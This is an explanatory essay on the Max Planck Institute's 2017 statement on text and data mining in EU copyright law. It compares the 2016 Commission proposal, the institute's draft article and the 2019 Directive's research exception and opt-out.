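# The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition on text and data mining in EU copyright law

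## Text and data mining, EU copyright law and the institute's 2017 statement

Text and data mining (mining, for short) is the automated analysis of digital text or data to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Its users include pharmaceutical and medical researchers, humanities scholars, journalists, financial firms and market researchers. It raises a copyright question because a computer usually has to copy a text before analysing it, and copyright gives the rightholder (the author, or often a publisher) control over copying.

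On 14 September 2016 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a new copyright law in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) (the 2016 proposal). A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. Article 3 would have let research organisations mine protected material without permission if they had lawful access to it. Four months later the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich objected. Reto Hilty and Heiko Richter's *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition* (2017) (the 2017 statement) set out an alternative that would have let anyone with lawful access mine the material, even if a contract prohibited it. The directive that the EU adopted in 2019 differed from both, and developers of generative AI later came to rely on part of it.

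### Where the copying happens

Suppose a pharmacologist wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug is linked to hearing loss. Her university subscribes to the journals she needs, and a search finds 40,000 articles, more than she could read. She downloads them as a mix of PDFs, web pages and scans of printed pages, then runs software that converts them all to plain text. A second program counts how often the drug and the symptom appear in the same sentence, and does the same for other drugs for comparison. The result is a table of numbers that contains no sentences from the articles.

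The table raises no copyright problem, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts. The files on her hard disk may raise one, because she made one set of copies by downloading and a second by converting. The second step is called normalisation, which means copying and converting material from different formats into one that a machine can search. Hilty and Richter locate the legal difficulty in this step. They argue that the analysis itself has no bearing on copyright, but that a reproduction usually comes before it because the datasets arrive in different formats. Sometimes the miner also has to sort the material into categories first.

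The exceptions include miners who work on bare facts and programs that make only fleeting copies. In its 2016 proposal, the European Commission acknowledged both cases in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Article 2(2) nonetheless defined mining very widely, covering "any automated analytical technique" that draws information out of digital text or data. A word count over a single novel would qualify, as would a bank's analysis of the financial press or the pharmacologist's mining of 40,000 articles. Article 3 narrowed the proposal by setting conditions on who could mine and for what purpose.

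### The rights at stake

The first right is the reproduction right. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) obliges member states to give authors the exclusive right to allow or forbid "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Performers, record and film producers and broadcasters have the same right over their recordings and broadcasts. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that copyright also protects the parts of a work because they share the originality of the whole, so copying selected passages instead of full articles may still fall under the right. *The Text and Data Mining Exception and the Enhancement of Access* warns that this broad wording could be read as a ban on any digital processing of works, even though mining usually doesn't affect their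 normal exploitation and most scientific authors agree to free searching and indexing of what they write.

Journal articles tend to sit in databases, which are subject to a second set of rules under the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996). The directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and that users can access individually. If the selection or arrangement is original, its author has a copyright in it, which includes control over copying (Article 5(a)). Article 7 gives a separate right, which does not require originality, to a database maker who has made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker can prevent others from extracting all or a substantial part of the contents, which means transferring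 them to another medium, even temporarily. The right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a fresh term.

This second right, the maker's right under Directive 96/9, applies whether or not copyright protects the database's contents. The European Commission therefore went a little too far when it wrote, in recital 8 of its 2016 proposal, that mining mere facts or data outside copyright needs no authorisation. For example, anyone may be free to use a table of laboratory measurements, but downloading a whole database of a hundred thousand such tables requires the maker's permission. A lawful user may extract insubstantial parts for any purpose, even if a contract says otherwise, but miners typically want the whole database, and the user may not extract parts repeatedly and systematically in a way that conflicts with its normal exploitation.

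An exception is a rule that permits, without consent, an act that an exclusive right would otherwise cover. EU law already had one for temporary copies. Under Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/29, a copy falls outside the rightholder's control if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is transient or incidental;
- it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- its sole purpose is to enable either a transmission in a network by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work;
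- it has no independent economic significance.

Recital 33 of the same directive gives browsing and caching as examples, which cover the copies that the pharmacologist's browser makes while she looks at an article. They don't cover her collection of plain-text files, which stays on the disk for as long as the project runs, and perhaps for years afterwards if colleagues want to check her result. Hilty and Richter conclude that the exception does not apply because mining usually requires a copy that is more than temporary. They cite point (a) of Article 5(1), on transmission in networks. Point (b), on lawful use, is the one that might help a miner, but a copy has to be transient or incidental under either. They do not mention that Article 5(1) lifts only the reproduction right in Directive 2001/29, and that the directive leaves the legal protection of databases as it was. Since even a temporary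 transfer counts as extraction, a program that deleted its copies within seconds could still infringe the database maker's right.

Both directives also allowed exceptions for scientific research, which came closer to what the pharmacologist needs. Under Article 5(3)(a) of Directive 2001/29, a member state may permit use for the sole purpose of illustration for teaching or scientific research, as far as the non-commercial purpose justifies it and as long as the user names the source where possible. Article 9(b) of Directive 96/9 contains a similar rule for extraction. Member states don't have to adopt either exception. The United Kingdom, then a member state, had introduced a mining rule for non-commercial research in 2014, and Germany was debating one. The European Commission wrote in recital 9 that the existing exceptions were optional and did not fully suit the technology, and that publishers'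 licences might exclude mining even for researchers whose libraries had paid for access. Whether the pharmacologist could go ahead thus depended on the country she worked in and the terms of her university's subscriptions.

### Article 3 of the 2016 proposal

The European Commission had considered four options: industry self-regulation; permitting mining for non-commercial research only; permitting it for commercial research as well, but only by certain beneficiaries; and permitting it for both kinds of research without restricting the beneficiaries. The Commission judged the third option the most proportionate and wrote it into the four paragraphs of Article 3.

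Paragraph 1 required every member state to provide an exception allowing research organisations to make reproductions and extractions in order to mine works for scientific research, provided they had lawful access to those works. The exception covered the reproduction right, both forms of database protection and a new right for press publishers that the European Commission was proposing in the same text. Because the exception was mandatory, researchers in every member state could have relied on the same basic rule.

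Most of the difficulty comes from the term "research organisation". Article 2(1) of the 2016 proposal defined it as a university, a research institute or any other organisation whose primary goal is to conduct scientific research, with or without teaching. The organisation also had to work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. In addition, no company with a decisive influence over the organisation could have preferential access to the results. A pharmaceutical company's own laboratory would ordinarily not qualify, but a university working with that company would, since recital 10 extended the benefit to public-private partnerships.

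Hilty and Richter summarise the exception as one for "not-for-profit research" and research with a public-interest objective. This is slightly inaccurate, because the restriction applied to the organisation doing the mining rather than to the research. The European Commission's choice of the third option over the second shows that a university could mine for a project with commercial aims. A start-up could not rely on Article 3 even if it intended to give its findings away.

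The other condition in paragraph 1 was lawful access. Recital 9 of the 2016 proposal gives subscriptions and open access licences as examples. Article 3 covered only what a research organisation may do with material it can already access, and gave no right to get past a paywall. Among subscription journals, the pharmacologist could mine only those her university pays for.

Paragraph 2 addressed the licences mentioned in recital 9 by making any contractual term contrary to the exception unenforceable. For example, a publisher could not enforce a clause in its contract with a university that banned mining.

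Under paragraph 3, rightholders could take measures to protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that host their works. The concern was that forty thousand downloads in one night look much like an attack on a server, and the European Commission expected a potentially high number of access requests. The measures could not go beyond what that aim required, and recital 12 added that they should not undermine the exception. A cap on downloads per hour might pass this test, but probably not if it was so low that the pharmacologist would need ten years. Under paragraph 4, member states were to encourage rightholders and research organisations to agree on best practices for applying these measures.

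Rightholders were to receive no compensation, because the European Commission expected the harm to them to be minimal (recital 13). Article 6 added the general safeguard of EU copyright law, under which an exception may apply only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Article 3 contained no rule on whether researchers could keep the normalised files after the analysis so that others could verify it.

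### The institute and its statement

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition studies intellectual property and competition law, along with related economics and technology. According to Hilty and Moscon (2017), in *Modernisation of the EU Copyright Rules*, it has done so since its founding in 1966 and regularly advises governmental bodies and other organisations. Hilty, then its managing director, led a team of eight that examined the Commission's whole copyright package of September 2016. Valentina Moscon, a senior research fellow, coordinated the work.

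Hilty and Heiko Richter wrote the part on mining, dated 14 January 2017. The institute's record lists an updated file of 23 February 2017 and a parallel publication as Research Paper No. 17-02. In September 2017 Hilty and Moscon gathered all the parts in an e-book, where the statement on mining is Part B, Chapter 1. This is version 1.2, which adds an executive summary but keeps the same argument and wording of the alternative article. The institute also answered questions from six member states about the package in *Contributions by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition* (Hilty and Moscon, 2017), but those answers concerned the liability of online platforms, not mining.

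Hilty and Richter began their 2017 statement by welcoming in principle the plan to allow mining for research without a licence. They argued that a clear rule would spare researchers and publishers a complicated clearance of rights and make investment less risky. Because data analysis was quickly growing in importance, they expected the effect on innovation to be "immense". They were also glad that the EU was acting before the member states' laws diverged. This is slightly at odds with their later prediction that differences in national implementation would fragment the law even further. The two passages are consistent only if the praise is for an EU rule as such and the warning is about this particular draft, with its many vague terms.

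Hilty and Richter objected that an exception for mining wrongly implies that mining is in itself a matter for copyright, when for someone with lawful access it is a normal use of digital content, much like reading. They also saw no good reason to limit the permission to research organisations when companies, start-ups and journalists could make discoveries by the same means.

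## Whether mining needs the rightholder's permission at all

The comparison with reading begins a longer argument. Hilty and Richter do not number its steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. A person with lawful access to a text may read it without asking the rightholder.
2. Finding and correlating information by computer is the normal use of digital content, as reading is the normal use of print.
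3. Mining usually requires normalised copies, but these give the user no independent use of the work.
4. A lawful user should be free to make the copies that a normal use technically requires, as the buyer of a computer program already is.

The Institute's researchers conclude that anyone with lawful access should be free to mine and to make the necessary copies. Nobody seriously disputes the freedom to read. The disagreement is about whether a computer's analysis is enough like reading to be treated the same way, and whether that similarity still matters once the computer has made a copy.

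### Reading by machine

The claim about normal use is easier to follow in German. In the English version of the 2017 statement, mining is no more relevant to copyright than "any other kind of use of the work". Taken literally, this can't be right, since printing copies of a novel is also a use, and copyright covers it. The German text uses *Werkgenuss*, the enjoyment of a work, which suggests reading, listening or looking. "Normal use" translates *bestimmungsgemäßer Gebrauch*, which is closer to "use for the intended purpose".

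That raises the question of whose intention counts. A publisher whose licence bans mining clearly did not sell access for that purpose. Hilty and Richter look instead to "today's technologies". They reason that because software can search and compare digital text, this is part of what digital text is for. In 2017 most people who opened a journal article online probably wanted to read it, so the claim is more convincing as a view of what lawful users should be able to do than as a description of their habits.

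Readers are free to take ideas and facts from a text, however well or badly they understand it, because nobody owns ideas or facts. A word count also takes only facts, so the objection that computers don't really read matters less in copyright terms than it might seem. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) largely share the institute's view of mining, but they also write in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* that a machine-learning system's grasp of what a cat is is not comparable to a person's.

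Scale is a harder problem. The pharmacologist might read a few hundred articles in a year, while her program can process 40,000. Leaving human reading free cost publishers little, because no reader could get through a whole catalogue. But Margoni and Kretschmer cite estimates that researchers publish over 1.5 million articles a year and that half of all papers are read only by their authors, referees and editors. The second figure comes from a 2007 magazine article and deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, much mining covers articles that few people would otherwise have opened.

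Recital 16 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (the 2019 Directive) treats the scale of mining as a danger to servers, as the 2016 proposal had. Hilty and Richter accept security measures that don't obstruct mining unnecessarily. Their draft article wouldn't prevent a publisher from charging a subscriber more for access because she plans to mine, but they don't discuss this possibility.

### When a copy exists

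The pharmacologist's conversion makes 40,000 copies, whereas reading a printed page makes none. Hilty and Richter admit that the conversion looks at first like format-shifting, such as turning a paper book into a digital file. But they distinguish the two because a digital book gives its owner a new way to read, while a normalised dataset only makes the analysis possible.

The files copied for mining can have an independent use, since a person can read a plain-text article. They lack one only if the law forbids it, and the draft article does this by allowing the copies "for the sole purpose of text and data mining".

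The obvious objection is that copying needs permission whatever its purpose. Hilty and Richter call the concept of reproduction in Directive 2001/29 very broad, but they don't show that a court could interpret it to exclude normalisation. They say the decisive reason for freeing the user from needing permission is that the rightholder doesn't have to do anything to enable mining, because the user can normalise the material herself. This explains why the publisher has no service to bill her for, but not why the copying should be free, since a publisher doesn't have to do anything for someone to photocopy a textbook either.

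In the *Infopaq* dispute, a media-monitoring service scanned newspaper pages, converted them to text, searched for keywords and captured each one with the five words on either side, deleting the files as it went. According to Margoni and Kretschmer, the existing exception for temporary copies already covered every step except the last, when the service printed the extracts. A miner whose software deletes its copies automatically may therefore have some protection from copyright claims.

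### What a narrow exception implies

Suppose a drug company signed a journal subscription in 2012 that doesn't mention mining. The company can argue that it paid for access and that analysing the articles is one way of using them. If the EU then adopts a mining exception for research organisations only, a court might conclude that everyone else needs permission, because otherwise the exception would be unnecessary.

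Hilty and Richter feared this inference, under which mining would become a "separable type of use" that a publisher could license on its own. A contract that didn't mention mining would then be read as not including it. The exception would cover the university, but the drug company would have to negotiate a new licence and could end up worse off than if the EU had done nothing.

The German version of the statement slightly overstates what the Commission had written. Recital 8 of the 2016 proposal required authorisation for the reproductions and extractions that mining may involve, but the German version describes it as requiring authorisation for mining itself. A careful court could distinguish the two. The distinction might be of little help to the drug company, since it would usually need the copies in order to mine.

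Margoni and Kretschmer draw the same inference and extend it to temporary copies. The exception for temporary copies applies only if the copy enables a lawful use, meaning one the rightholder has authorised or the law does not restrict. They argue that if the law now treats mining as a restricted act, even temporary copies made for mining fall outside that exception unless one of the new mining exceptions applies. The new exceptions, which were meant to help miners, would then have removed a freedom that some miners already had.

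This very likely goes too far. The 2019 Directive's exceptions cover reproductions and extractions made for mining, so they need not imply that the analysis itself is restricted. Recital 9 also provides that the older exception "should continue to apply". Margoni and Kretschmer acknowledge the recital and call the conflict odd and probably unforeseen.

### The field exemption and its limits

Hilty and Richter wanted to prevent the inference with a field exemption, which places an act outside the exclusive right from the start, whereas an exception permits an act that the right covers. The pharmacologist could mine under either, but the difference matters in doubtful cases because courts interpret exceptions strictly, as Margoni and Kretschmer point out, and the rightholder keeps control of whatever an exception leaves out. Margoni and Kretschmer also note that the label can vary for the same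 act. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, classes quotation as a free use, while Directive 2001/29 lists it as an exception.

The draft article doesn't fully reflect the theory. It provides that a person with lawful access "is allowed, without the rightholder's consent", to mine, and a court could easily read this as an exception. Margoni and Kretschmer suggest that the legislature could have stated that extracting unprotected facts and data from protected works does not infringe copyright. That wording is closer to a true field exemption, although it would also have to mention the copies.

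The exemption is also narrower than the comparison with reading suggests, because it covers only a person who has her own lawful access and does the mining herself. A company with its own subscriptions could mine the articles and apparently sell its findings, but it could not normalise the articles and sell the resulting dataset. The pharmacologist could not leave her files with such a company either, and she would have to store them in a way that prevented unauthorised use by third parties.

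The ban on outside services is meant to protect publishers from competition. It is also part of the answer to the objection that free mining would destroy the market for mining licences. Hilty and Richter reply that publishers could still sell normalised data and charge commercial customers more for it, though customers would be paying for the preparation rather than for permission to mine. Hilty and Richter expect profit-oriented users to buy such services often, because converting the data themselves is more work.

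This is plausible, but they give no figures for what publishers earned from mining licences or what customers would pay for preparation alone. Under their rule, publishers could charge little more than it would cost the customer to do the conversion herself, a limit that doesn't apply when they sell permission. Still, a licence market can't settle whether mining needs permission, because publishers can sell permission only if the law lets them refuse it.

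### The comparison with software

The main precedent for the field exemption is the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC on the legal protection of computer programs* (2009) (the Software Directive). A computer has to copy a program into its memory to run it, so requiring permission for each copy would make a purchased program useless. Article 5(1) removes the need for authorisation where copying is necessary to use the program for its intended purpose. Article 5(3) lets a user "observe, study or test" a program to find the ideas and principles behind it. Similarly, a miner wants to make the necessary copies and extract the unprotected information.

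Hilty and Richter quote both provisions but leave out a condition from each:

- Article 5(1) begins with the words "In the absence of specific contractual provisions", so a contract can restrict the copying.
- Article 5(3) applies only while the user is loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as he is already entitled to do. It gives him no right to make further copies.

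Article 8 of the Software Directive voids contract terms that conflict with Article 5(3), but not those that conflict with Article 5(1). Unlike either of these exceptions, the institute's draft would both allow new copies and override any contract that forbids them.

The difference is smaller than the text alone suggests, because recital 13 adds that a contract may not prohibit the loading and running necessary to use a lawfully acquired program, or the correction of its errors. The Court of Justice dealt with error correction in *Top System* (2021), in which a Belgian government agency had decompiled a program, turning its machine code back into something a programmer can read. According to IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022), the Court allowed decompilation to the extent needed to correct errors, subject to the conditions in the contract.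 The law firm Wiggin understands the judgment to mean that a contract can regulate how the buyer corrects errors but can't forbid the correction. Applied to mining, this rule would let a publisher set conditions but not refuse outright, which is more moderate than the institute's rule.

Whether Article 5(1) is a field exemption is also debatable. The heading of Article 5 in the Software Directive is "Exceptions to the restricted acts", and recital 13 refers to a "limited exception". But Article 4(1) supports the institute's reading. It grants the exclusive rights "subject to the provisions of Articles 5 and 6", so Article 5 can be read as marking where those rights end.

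The analogy with software shows what a legislature could enact, not what the law on journal articles already was. Article 4(1)(a) expressly requires permission for the copies involved in loading and running a program, so the EU needed Article 5(1) to allow those copies without permission. Journal articles had no equivalent rule. They are also useful without one, since a subscriber who can't mine them can still read them. The copies are necessary only for mining, and the dispute is over whether mining is part of what she paid for.

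Hilty and Richter call their proposal a "regulatory model" and drafted a new article for it, so they presumably thought legislation was needed. They confuse the matter by adding that a rightholder who gives access in a form that enables mining grants an "implied license". A licence is a form of consent, and an act outside the exclusive right doesn't need consent. An implied licence also would not normally survive an express ban. Only a statute could override the contract, as they wanted.

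### Support for the argument

Margoni and Kretschmer reach much the same conclusion without relying on normal use. They argue that a well-designed law would need no exception for mining, because extracting facts from a text takes none of the author's expression. The broad reproduction right defeats this principle in practice, since a computer can't extract the unprotected facts without copying the protected article that contains them. They recall that, before Directive 2001/29, a legal advisory board had warned the Commission that such a broad right would take the copyright monopoly "one step too far".

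This form of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what publishers intend or how most people use a journal. But Margoni and Kretschmer don't treat it as a description of existing law. In a 2018 blog post, they wrote that a machine-learning algorithm analysing a poem almost certainly infringes copyright because it makes a temporary copy, and that an exception was therefore necessary in practice. Four years later, they still preferred to redefine the reproduction right, but they thought this was highly unlikely to happen and suggested a broad exception for "computational uses" as a compromise.

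Geiger (2021), in *The Missing Goal-Scorers in the Artificial Intelligence Team*, argues from fundamental rights. He says that the right to information includes an active right to search existing sources, which in a digital environment implies being able to mine them lawfully for research. He gives the example of the Panama Papers, in which journalists searched more than a million offshore bank documents for evidence of tax evasion. The example illustrates well why mining matters outside universities, but it is awkward for the institute, whose rule requires lawful access and so would probably not cover leaked documents.

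Geiger's support is also only partial. He asks for robust exceptions and suggests that rightholders could be paid for commercial mining, which would be strange if mining were legally the same as reading. He is not entirely independent either, since he was an affiliated senior researcher at the institute.

The EU legislature accepted part of the argument. Recital 9 of the 2019 Directive states that mining unprotected facts or data requires no authorisation "under copyright law", which leaves room for the separate database right. It also notes that some mining involves no reproduction, or only temporary copies that the older exception already permits. Mining as such is therefore not a restricted act. The institute can't take much credit for this, since the Commission had already acknowledged the cases of unprotected facts and temporary copies in 2016.

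The recital does not cover the copies that Hilty and Richter most wanted to exempt. Under recital 8, mining can involve protected acts, for example when data are normalised, and even users with lawful access need permission for those acts unless an exception applies. Under recital 18, rightholders "should remain able to license" uses outside the research exception and the older exceptions. The legislature therefore chose to preserve the licensing market, which the institute's rule would have reduced to a market for preparing material.

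## Who may mine, and who may refuse

The market for text and data mining licences had been in dispute since the 2016 proposal, because anyone outside the proposed exception would have to buy permission from publishers. The legislature preserved that market in 2019. The final law contains one exception for research and another for everyone, and rightholders can override only the second.

### The dispute over beneficiaries

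Hilty and Richter agreed with the Commission that mining is particularly useful to science, but they didn't accept that start-ups, journalists and information intermediaries (businesses that help others find information) had less to discover. They also expected the definition of a research organisation to cause lengthy litigation up to the Court of Justice, because many of its terms were vague and it was hard to tell which public-interest missions and public-private partnerships would qualify. They gave more weight to competition, because European companies that do research would need licences while some of their competitors faced no similar restriction.

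The point about discovery concerns only the benefits of mining. A start-up's project may be as valuable as a professor's, but free mining by companies could cost publishers more than free mining by universities. On competition, Hilty and Richter name no country and give no figures. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, names the United States in its *General Opinion on the EU Copyright Reform Package* (2017), issued ten days after the statement. Companies that mine there are likely to benefit from fair use, a flexible defence that allows some copying without consent.

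The European Copyright Society wanted the law to permit mining for commercial research, journalism "and any other purpose". It preferred to take mining out of the reproduction right, much like the institute's field exemption. It argued that mining takes ideas rather than expression and doesn't affect the market for the works. It also argued that requiring a licence discourages research without encouraging anyone to create new works. This is plausible for scientific authors, who rarely earn anything from their articles, but less obvious for newspapers, which might spend licence income on reporting.

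According to a May 2017 paper on the website of IFLA (2017), the international library federation, if everyone outside a university needs a licence, a company that mines the open web would have to negotiate with the owner of every site it copies, which is hardly possible. Agence Europe's *In copyright domain, European Parliament study recommends broader exception for text mining* reports that a study from the Parliament's research service also advised against restricting the exception to research bodies. This was in February 2018, when the negotiations were well advanced.

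Publishers' representatives disagreed at a hearing in Brussels in March 2017, arguing that there was no evidence of a need for additional mandatory exceptions (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Hilty and Richter's statement gives this objection some support, since it describes commercial users who were already working with scientific publishers. If companies can buy what they need, publishers may fairly ask why the law should let them have it for free.

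The Commission's reasoning also helps the publishers. It had ruled out compensation partly because the exception was so narrow, so an exception for pharmaceutical companies and banks would need a new justification for paying nothing. Hilty and Richter's justification was that publishers could earn money by preparing data instead.

Still, the limit on beneficiaries needs evidence too. The European Copyright Society complained that the Commission's proposals as a whole, including this limit, lacked solid economic evidence. It is also hard to count the projects that a journalist or a small company never started because the licences would have cost too much.

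### The institute's draft article

Hilty and Richter's alternative to Article 3 has five paragraphs:

1. A person may mine works to which she has lawful access without the rightholder's consent. For the sole purpose of mining, she may also copy them and extract the contents of databases.
2. Rightholders who market works primarily for research must provide research organisations that lack lawful access with datasets they can use only for mining. The rightholders may request a reasonable payment.
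3. Contract terms contrary to paragraph 1 or 2 are unenforceable.
4. Rightholders may take the measures necessary to keep their networks and databases secure and intact, but these must not hamper mining unnecessarily.
5. Member states must designate a facility to store mining datasets safely and make them accessible for verification only.

Paragraph 2 is the most unusual part because it would have required publishers to supply something, while everything else in the debate concerned what people could do with material they already had. Hilty and Richter included it because their own rule, which gives anyone with lawful access a right to mine, lets the universities with the largest library budgets mine the most and leaves smaller institutions further behind.

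The Institute pointed out that some providers already sold normalised data for mining without giving the customer access to the articles. As far as it could see, nobody had developed this service for research organisations. It left the form of delivery open so that publishers could regulate themselves and perhaps combine their collections. A university interested in heart disease could then, for example, obtain one dataset from several publishers' journals.

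The Institute justified the duty by pointing to the payment and to the limited overlap between mining and reading. A researcher who can only run searches on a dataset can't use it to keep up with her discipline, so she still needs the journals. This is convincing for a university that wants both to read and to mine, but one that wants only to mine might cancel its subscription and ask for the cheaper dataset.

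The remaining risk was reconversion, or turning a dataset back into readable articles and using them instead of a subscription. Hilty and Richter replied that this would take some effort. It would also be illegal, because it would make a new copy that neither the contract nor any statute permits.

Neither reply is very reassuring for a publisher. If the dataset consists of plain text, a person can read it without converting anything. The publisher could supply word counts instead, but the pharmacologist's program checks whether a drug and a symptom appear in the same sentence, so she needs the sentences. Datasets that are more useful for mining are generally easier to read. A ban on reconverting files helps only if the publisher finds out about violations, and a university could reconvert files on its own computers without anyone noticing. A secure server that runs the researcher's program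 and returns only the results would be a better answer, and the open wording of paragraph 2 seems to allow one.

The paragraph also relies on vague terms. It uses the Commission's definition of a research organisation, which Hilty and Richter had criticised a few pages earlier, and adds "primarily for research purposes" and "reasonable payment". The definition would matter less, since a company would no longer need to meet it in order to mine. But a publisher and a university could easily spend years arguing over what payment is reasonable, and the draft names nobody to settle the dispute.

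Paragraph 5 is included because other scientists may need the same data to check a result. Hilty and Richter thought that researchers might have to keep their datasets unless a repeated analysis was certain to give the same result. They also thought any EU national should be able to use the facility for checking. The draft doesn't specify who must deposit a dataset or for how long. Read literally, it also covers a bank's datasets, although the reasons given for it concern only science.

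### The draft report of March 2017

Amendments closely resembling the institute's text soon appeared in the European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a directive* (2017). Therese Comodini Cachia proposed them as rapporteur, the member responsible for steering the directive through the legal affairs committee. They extended the exception to any "person who has lawful access", provided that the copies served only for mining. They also required research publishers to give research organisations without access "datasets that enable them to carry out only text and data mining", almost the same wording as the institute's "datasets that enable them to carry out text and data mining only". Another amendment obliged member states to designate a storage facility for verification.

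Comodini Cachia didn't adopt everything. She kept the legal form of an exception, although her new recital accepted that the copyright issue lies in access and normalisation rather than analysis. She also tied the publisher's payment to the cost of formatting the data, which is stricter and clearer than "reasonable". Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, welcomed the amendments in *European Parliament legal affairs committee pushes for strong exception* (2017), but wanted people outside research organisations to be able to request datasets too.

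This is the best evidence that the 2017 statement influenced the legislation. The draft report doesn't name the institute when it explains the mining amendments. Its annex lists "Max Planck Institute", without specifying which of the many, among just over a hundred entries for those who gave input. Springer Nature and an international association of scientific publishers are also listed. In a post the day before, Communia (2017) wrote that the rapporteur seemed to have listened to research organisations, libraries and others, including Communia itself. The wider group of beneficiaries could therefore have come from many sources. But the dataset duty is so specific, and so similar in wording to the institute's draft, that Comodini Cachia or her staff very probably worked from that draft.

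Her version didn't last. According to Felix Reda's *Article 3 of the proposed EU copyright reform/expansion*, a critical guide by a member of the European Parliament, she left the Parliament, her successor distanced himself from her position, and their political group, the centre-right EPP, came to oppose a wider exception. Other committees suggested smaller extensions. The internal market committee wanted to add cultural heritage institutions, and the industry committee small start-ups less than three years old.

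Reda also quotes the institute against the Commission, though not quite accurately. He presents its warning of a "fragmentary and incoherent legal development" as a criticism of limiting the exception to research institutions. Hilty and Richter were objecting more broadly to regulating mining through an isolated copyright rule when mining was only one of many ways to analyse data. A wider exception, which Reda supported, would not have answered that objection.

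### How the opt-out arose

The permission for everyone else came from the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate. By December 2017 its Estonian presidency had added an Article 3a, which appears in the Council's *Presidency compromise proposal* (2017). The article would have allowed member states to let anyone with lawful access make temporary copies and extractions for mining, unless the rightholder had expressly reserved the use, and this right to reserve is the origin of the opt-out.

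It began as part of a modest measure. The presidency wanted to help people who mined publicly available web pages and made only temporary copies, but couldn't be sure they met every condition of the older exception for such copies. Miners would not be allowed to keep the copies afterwards. Several governments supported the main idea and a couple opposed it.

The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2018) shows that the dispute continued into April 2018. Some governments wanted to restrict Article 3a further, for instance to works freely available online. The majority refused, and the Bulgarian presidency left the article unchanged.

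The exception became Article 4 of the 2019 Directive, which made it mandatory for every member state. The final text drops the word "temporary" and lets miners keep their copies for as long as mining requires. It also extends the exception to computer programs. The opt-out remains, but it now applies to a much more valuable permission, which developers of generative AI later relied on.

Article 4(3) requires an express reservation "in an appropriate manner". For content publicly available online, under recital 18, only machine-readable means are appropriate, including metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough. Article 7(1) makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the research exception in Article 3, but not if they conflict with Article 4.

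Article 4 therefore addresses one of Hilty and Richter's main concerns but not another. They had feared that courts would read a contract's silence about mining as a refusal. Under Article 4, silence permits mining unless the rightholder has made a reservation elsewhere. They had also wanted the user's right to survive an express ban, but it does so only for research. The final law omits the dataset duty and mentions the storage facility only in recital 15, as something member states may arrange. The statement may have influenced Comodini Cachia's draft, but little of its distinctive content reached the law.

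The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Medienspiegel EU-Urheberrechtsreform* (2019), a collection of press coverage, includes Hilty's reaction to the Parliament's vote of 26 March 2019. He thought the directive went in the right direction on some points but fell far short of its original aims, and that copyright would become more restrictive and harder to understand. In an interview ten days earlier, he had said that Europe's ambitions in artificial intelligence appeared unrealistic without a more fundamental rethinking of copyright. These interviews dealt mainly with online platforms and press publishers, so they are weak evidence of what he thought of Article 4.

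### The texts compared

| | 2016 proposal, Article 3 | Institute's draft | 2019 Directive, Article 3 | 2019 Directive, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Research organisations | Anyone; only research organisations can demand datasets | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
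| Access | Lawful access | Lawful access, or a paid dataset for research organisations without it | Lawful access, including to material free online | Lawful access, including to material free online |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Unenforceable under Article 7(1) | Article 7(1) gives no protection |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | No, but security measures are allowed | No, but security measures are allowed | No, but security measures are allowed | Yes, by an express reservation |
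| Storage | No rule | National facility, for verification only | Secure storage; copies may be kept for research, including verification | For as long as mining requires |

Article 3 of the 2019 Directive is in one respect more generous to universities than the institute's draft. Recital 11 lets research organisations rely on private partners to carry out the mining, including by using the partners' technology. The pharmacologist could therefore bring in a specialist company, which Hilty and Richter's rule would not have allowed.

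### A start-up with subscriptions

Suppose a start-up with six employees is looking for unknown side effects of drugs and subscribes to twenty journals. Five of the subscription contracts ban mining, and the other fifteen don't mention it.

Under the 2016 proposal, the start-up would have had no right to mine any of the twenty, because it would not have counted as a research organisation. It could have bought licences or joined a university in a public-private partnership. Under the institute's draft, it could have mined all twenty, because the five bans would have been unenforceable, but it would have had to do the normalising itself or pay the publishers for prepared data.

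Under Article 4, the start-up can mine the fifteen journals whose contracts don't mention mining, provided the publishers haven't reserved their rights in some other way. It needs permission to mine the other five. A publisher of any of the fifteen can still add a ban when the contract comes up for renewal, or issue a declaration before then. Article 4 doesn't specify what happens to copies the start-up made before the declaration. In practice, the start-up's freedom to mine depends on how many publishers object, and objecting is easy for a large publisher with standard contracts.

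### A university without subscriptions

Suppose the pharmacologist moves to a smaller university that subscribes to none of the journals she needs. The 2016 proposal would have let her mine open access articles but nothing behind a paywall. The 2019 Directive gives much the same result. Under recital 14, lawful access includes content that is freely available online, so she can also mine articles that publishers have put online for free. For the rest, she could ask a colleague at a subscribing university to run the analysis and send her only the table of results.

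Only the institute's draft would have entitled her to demand datasets of the paywalled journals from the publishers in return for a reasonable payment. Oddly, this would have left her better off than her old university in one respect. A subscriber has lawful access, so it couldn't have used paragraph 2 and would have had to normalise the articles itself or pay whatever the publisher charged to do it.

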